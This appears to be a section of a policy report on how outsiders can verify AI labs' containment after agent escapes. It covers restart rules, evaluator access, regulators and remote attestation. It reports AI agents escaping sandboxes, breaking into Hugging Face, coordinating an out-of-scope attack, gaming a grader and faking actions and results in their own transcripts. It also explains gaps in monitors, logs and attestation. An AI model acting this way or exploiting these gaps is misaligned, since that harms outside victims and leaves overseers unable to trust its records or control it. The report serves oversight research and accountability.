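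Speed also makes it easier to weaken a rule. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

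Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a weaker one that depends partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training alone. That is a reasonable view of the race, but it is also a good reason not to rely on a company's promise to stop, because companies are likely to weaken such promises when competition makes them hard to keep.

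Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the former OpenAI staff who argue that the company cannot make AI safe on its own, want outside control for similar reasons. Not For Private Gain is mainly about whether OpenAI's nonprofit parent is holding the company to its mission. The companies have also moved toward outside control. OpenAI now asks governments to enact safety and security requirements for developers, and Amodei wants government to be able to block dangerous training. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, reports their argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. They propose shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards, but do not say where the first threshold would be or how to pass it.

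People now disagree less about whether outside rules should exist than about who writes the technical conditions and who can refuse a restart. Different people can do these two jobs. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, FirstEnergy's engineers designed the repairs and the NRC decided whether they were enough. An AI regulator could likewise require that no single compromised service can open a route to the internet, and let the company decide how to meet that requirement.

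The regulator would also have to decide much faster than the NRC did. If a halt normally lasts 11 days, a review that takes months amounts to a ban, and companies would have a strong reason not to report the next escape. To decide within days, the regulator's staff would have to know the company's systems before anything went wrong.

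## What outsiders can verify

A regulator could not sensibly decide whether to allow a restart without knowing if the company had met the conditions. OpenAI now holds nearly all the evidence, and most of what outsiders know comes from its own posts.

### Evidence for each requirement

The table's second column lists evidence that should persuade a sceptical outsider who could see it, though OpenAI may not collect all of it.

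| Requirement | Evidence that would show compliance | Who can see it now | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A complete list of running workloads with the sandbox each one uses | OpenAI's staff; the public has a description of the design | The list may omit a workload, or an approved sandbox may have an unknown flaw |
| Network limits | The rules in force on every gateway and shared service, and the results of frequent attempts to get past them | OpenAI's staff; the public has a description of the policy | A blocked direct connection says nothing about indirect routes, and someone may change a setting after the test |
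| Monitoring coverage | The share of workloads monitored, detection rates on planted cases, and a random sample of runs that the monitors passed as harmless | OpenAI's staff; METR and Apollo Research for parts of it | Coverage of 99% can leave out the riskiest 1%, and agents may have faked part of the record |
| Shutdown time | Unannounced drills on real workloads | OpenAI's staff; the public has the 35-second figure | The clock starts at the halt order, so the figure leaves out detection and judgement |
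| Red-team results | Every attack that testers tried, with the model they used and the exact configuration they attacked | OpenAI's staff and its outside testers; the public has a summary | The tester may be weak, or the copy it attacked may differ from the real system |

Shutdown time is probably the easiest of these to check. An assessor could start a harmless job, order a halt without warning and time how long the job takes to stop. Isolation is much harder to check, because the assessor has to be sure that the list of workloads is complete.

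If a company runs 10,000 workloads and one is in the wrong sandbox, an assessor who inspects 300 at random has a 3% chance of picking it. That figure no longer applies if the company chooses the 300. OpenAI's own staff overlooked a running model in July, and an outsider working from their list would have missed it too. A list that Control Room generates should be better evidence than one from staff.

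### Whether a rule still holds

Anyone can read OpenAI's announcement and confirm that the company has a rule against live internet access in frontier training. To find out whether OpenAI followed the rule on a particular day, somebody has to try to reach the internet from a training sandbox that day or examine that day's network records. Neither check shows that OpenAI is still following the rule a month later, because engineers may have changed a filter or added a service since then.

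The September escape happened in a run that was supposed to use only stored web pages. The policy was good, so an outsider who checked only the policy would not have found the problem.

A thorough assessment can also go out of date quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment period ended on March 16, and OpenAI's agents made their first known attempt to get out through the package service 53 days later. When METR published the report on May 19, agents at OpenAI had been leaving one another notes for a week.

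METR's report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them sandbox escapes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But readers could not learn from the report what was happening in OpenAI's clusters in May.

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as evaluators' access. For restart conditions, repeatability may matter most. An assessor who could run a simple connection test at any time, without notice, would learn more about whether containment still holds next month than one who did a single in-depth study.

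### The August 2026 investigation

The most detailed outside check on OpenAI so far is the investigation that Wijk and colleagues published on August 26. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to answer questions raised by their first draft and later to give them fuller records. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

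OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records the team read were from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions about matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The agreement excluded the May incidents in training and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs, so the investigation did not test any of the restart conditions.

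On the questions it did cover, it added a good deal to the company's account, including the figures of about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The team also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

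OpenAI said publicly that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the grader worked, since many already had the answer and were trying to make it look as if they had obtained it properly. One agent did much of the organising, sending about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

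The most important finding for future checks is that an unaltered log can contain false information. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, the investigators found actions or results that agents had faked. OpenAI had reported that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read, but in these cases the logs accurately recorded false content. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' preparations were visible in the same transcripts. A more skilful agent might leave less evidence, so an assessor who relies on transcripts should compare them with records from the network and the host machines.

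The team made one such comparison, between agents' transcripts and messages on the board. Its first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which could have missed agents that behaved differently. After OpenAI supplied a broader set, the team picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not left out a large part of the activity, although OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board. The copy dated from July 20, after agents had gained rights that might have let them alter the board.

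Before starting this investigation, METR had described what a full one would need. The Decoder lists the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. The August team had nearly complete transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not run the research model, which OpenAI had encrypted, and how training had produced the behaviour was out of scope. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and had suggested narrower ones to establish basic facts more quickly, which the August work did well.

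### How independent the investigators were

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and holds no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot take away. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges was writing about Anthropic, but the same objections apply to METR's work at OpenAI.

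OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the August report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they point out, such as how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from agents' reasoning, whereas their private report had more than 100.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the team knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report and agreeing on redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

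Their statement is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI did not hide an important finding on the seven questions, but it doesn't resolve the objection about scope. OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, which falls within the agreed period, but the questions did not cover the company's response. A completely honest investigator could therefore produce a report that omits the most awkward decision.

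OpenAI publicly answered this type of criticism in November, when discussing its later programme for outside assessors. It told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. That may be so, but an assessor who hopes for a deeper relationship with OpenAI has a reason to soften its criticism.

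### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company under an agreed scope. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many of the risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as which workloads it monitors, and nobody can learn about those procedures by talking to the finished model.

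In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. The table compares what followed.

| Assessor | Scope and access | What it can publish | Redaction and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people with broad access to internal tools, for risk assessments | Its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto | Anthropic can require redactions; METR can disclose that it did so and whether they mattered |
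| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, with a second study of monitoring planned | Its findings | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
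| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests of alignment | A report under its own editorial control | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training runs | Findings as the work progresses | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

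*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for a disclosure period before publication. OpenAI had asked for this in September to give itself time to fix what assessors found, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is reasonable when assessors find an open route to the internet, since publishing that early would help attackers, but it is harder to justify when they find that OpenAI's staff ignored an alert.

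Giving outside assessors access does not guarantee that the public learns much. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they have to take its word. In August, by contrast, METR could publish most of the important evidence, but only on a narrow set of questions.

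Transluce's restriction is the most relevant to containment. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the July attack, and if Transluce's staff saw a similar model misbehave, they could not publish the result. They could give it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the full, unredacted report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, another critic and the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the programme's assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

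By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of Apollo's work. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). The original plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covered training, evaluations and internal use, which is more than one part of one model's training. But OpenAI had planned the work in stages, so the two sides may partly be arguing about what belongs in the first stage. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work.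 Without that right, outsiders might not have heard about the disagreement until the final report, if at all.

Even if every assessor at OpenAI gets all the access it wants, none of the four assessments will focus on whether the sandboxes and network limits work, although OpenAI strengthened those first before restarting work. The assessments deal with models' behaviour, the tests of that behaviour, and monitoring.

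### Whether an assessor can block a restart

No assessor appears to have the power to stop a run or block a restart. Transluce can take disagreements about its access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee. The committee could raise a problem with the board, which can overrule management, but Transluce's terms don't require OpenAI to wait for that to happen.

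Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits their access but not their authority. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors, whereas bank supervisors have a legal right to be there, so the bank cannot remove them, and their regulator can order the bank to change its behaviour.

An assessor can still penalize a developer for a bad restart by publishing a critical report. But OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days, while Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, so a report on either schedule would appear long after the run had resumed.

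Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that assessors try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. This would suit restarts well. For example, a company could state that no training workload can reach the internet through any shared service, and an assessor already on site could try to disprove that claim within days. The company could also promise not to restart until the assessor had replied in writing, and outsiders would be able to see if it broke that promise.

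### Official routes

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers to inspect AI models and their providers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and ask for access to the source code. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was looking into the agents' intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

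If the Act's research exemption doesn't prevent it, the Commission could request the evidence that the public lacks, such as the network rules in force on a given day or a list of unmonitored workloads. It would be better placed to establish what happened in July than to check a restart that takes place within days. It has no duty to publish the technical evidence it collects.

In the United States, Congress has mostly asked questions. OpenAI disclosed in a September letter to two House members that automated shutdown was unfinished. Apollo Research says its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified in the Senate about misaligned AI. A company can decline to answer a legislator's letter, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence, and a knowingly false answer can be a crime. The committee still depends on experts to tell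 it which documents to request.

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are useful because they will happen whether or not anything has gone wrong, but they will start too late for any of the 2026 restarts. If each day brings a 1% chance of a new gap, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one appearing in the year between audits is about 97%. The audits would be far more useful if auditors examined the whole year's dated test results, including the failures, instead of the settings on the day they visited.

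### What affected companies, researchers and employees can reveal

Hugging Face found the July intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to The Decoder, it had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's later forensic analysis reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. This evidence is valuable because OpenAI did not select it. But Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own machines, so the two companies had to match their records to establish whose agents were responsible.

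However, a month without reports from victims is poor evidence that containment held, because victims may not notice a break-in. In Anthropic's incidents, the two affected organisations that the company had reached did not know that Claude had broken in. Hugging Face runs a large technical platform and faced hundreds of agents at once, so it had the skill and the opportunity to notice. A small firm that one agent enters through a weak password may never find out. Outsiders cannot detect an escape that stays within the developer's own network.

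Independent researchers can look for flaws before anyone exploits them. METR and Redwood Research did this at OpenAI in October, but they needed the company's cooperation. An uninvited researcher who attacked a company's training cluster would break the law in most countries and could cause the kind of accident that security measures are meant to prevent.

Employees know things that no outside test will show, such as whether someone overruled a warning. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain serious dangers or breaches of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection may not cover an engineer who notices a badly configured filter, because the engineer may not have that kind of job and may not be able to connect the filter to a catastrophe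 on the scale the law defines.

The clearest public case is OpenAI's firing of three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR reported that he told his followers on X that OpenAI was quietly abandoning Altman's promise of employee-like access. His complaint concerns the auditors' access and does not reveal a hidden breach. The public record does not show whether OpenAI fired the three for raising concerns.

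Embedded assessors are not a good substitute for a protected channel. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also prevent Apollo from publishing a tip about a missing log, because Apollo may be unable to verify the tip without the log.

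### Remote attestation

All these routes require outsiders to trust people or records. Remote attestation offers a technical form of proof about one narrow matter, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement of the software the computer is running. It would work roughly as follows for a machine that hosts sandboxes:

1. When the machine starts, each piece of software calculates a fingerprint of the next piece before running it. The fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if even one character of the software changes.
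2. A protected chip combines each fingerprint with those before it. If R is the value stored so far, m is the new fingerprint and H is the fingerprint function, the chip replaces R with H(R, m). Software that runs later can add to this value but cannot set it back.
3. An outside verifier sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the stored value together with the random number, using a key that only the chip holds. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer.
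5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate, and compares the stored value with the one that the approved software should produce.

The verifier also has to know what the approved software does. A fingerprint of secret software proves only that the company is running the same software as before, so someone the verifier trusts has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces that fingerprint.

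| Claim about a sandbox | What attestation could establish |
|---|---|
| The host started the approved micro virtual machine software | Yes, if the hardware is sound |
| The approved network settings were in place | Only for settings that the machine included in its fingerprints; a firewall elsewhere needs its own attestation |
| No agent has taken over the host since it started | Usually not, because an attack on running software need not change the start-up fingerprints |
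| The software has no unknown flaws | No |
| Every workload runs in such a sandbox | Not by itself |

Attestation would have done little to prevent the July escape, because the package service was running its normal software and a signed statement would only have confirmed that. It might have helped in September, but only if the fingerprinted settings had included the misconfigured filter and someone had known the correct setting to compare it with.

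Remote attestation is most useful for detecting unannounced changes, which site visits are least able to catch. After inspecting a configuration once, an assessor could request a fresh attestation every hour and would learn within the hour if a machine had restarted with different software.

The last row of the table is harder to verify, because a company could attest 1,000 good machines and leave out another 50. One remedy is for the inference engine to withhold output from any sandbox whose host cannot produce a valid statement. Apple devices use a similar check when they send AI requests to the company's Private Cloud Compute service. They send data only to servers that attest to running software Apple has made public. In a training cluster, though, the company would control both the sandboxes and the inference engine, so outsiders would also need attestation from the engine and some way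 to know that no other copy of the model was running.

The hardware is also less trustworthy because the company owns it. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret signing keys from some current server systems. A company with such a key could sign false attestations about its own sandboxes. An agent inside a sandbox can't attach equipment to a circuit board, so attestation remains useful to a company guarding against its models. An outsider who doubts the company itself would also need to inspect the machines.
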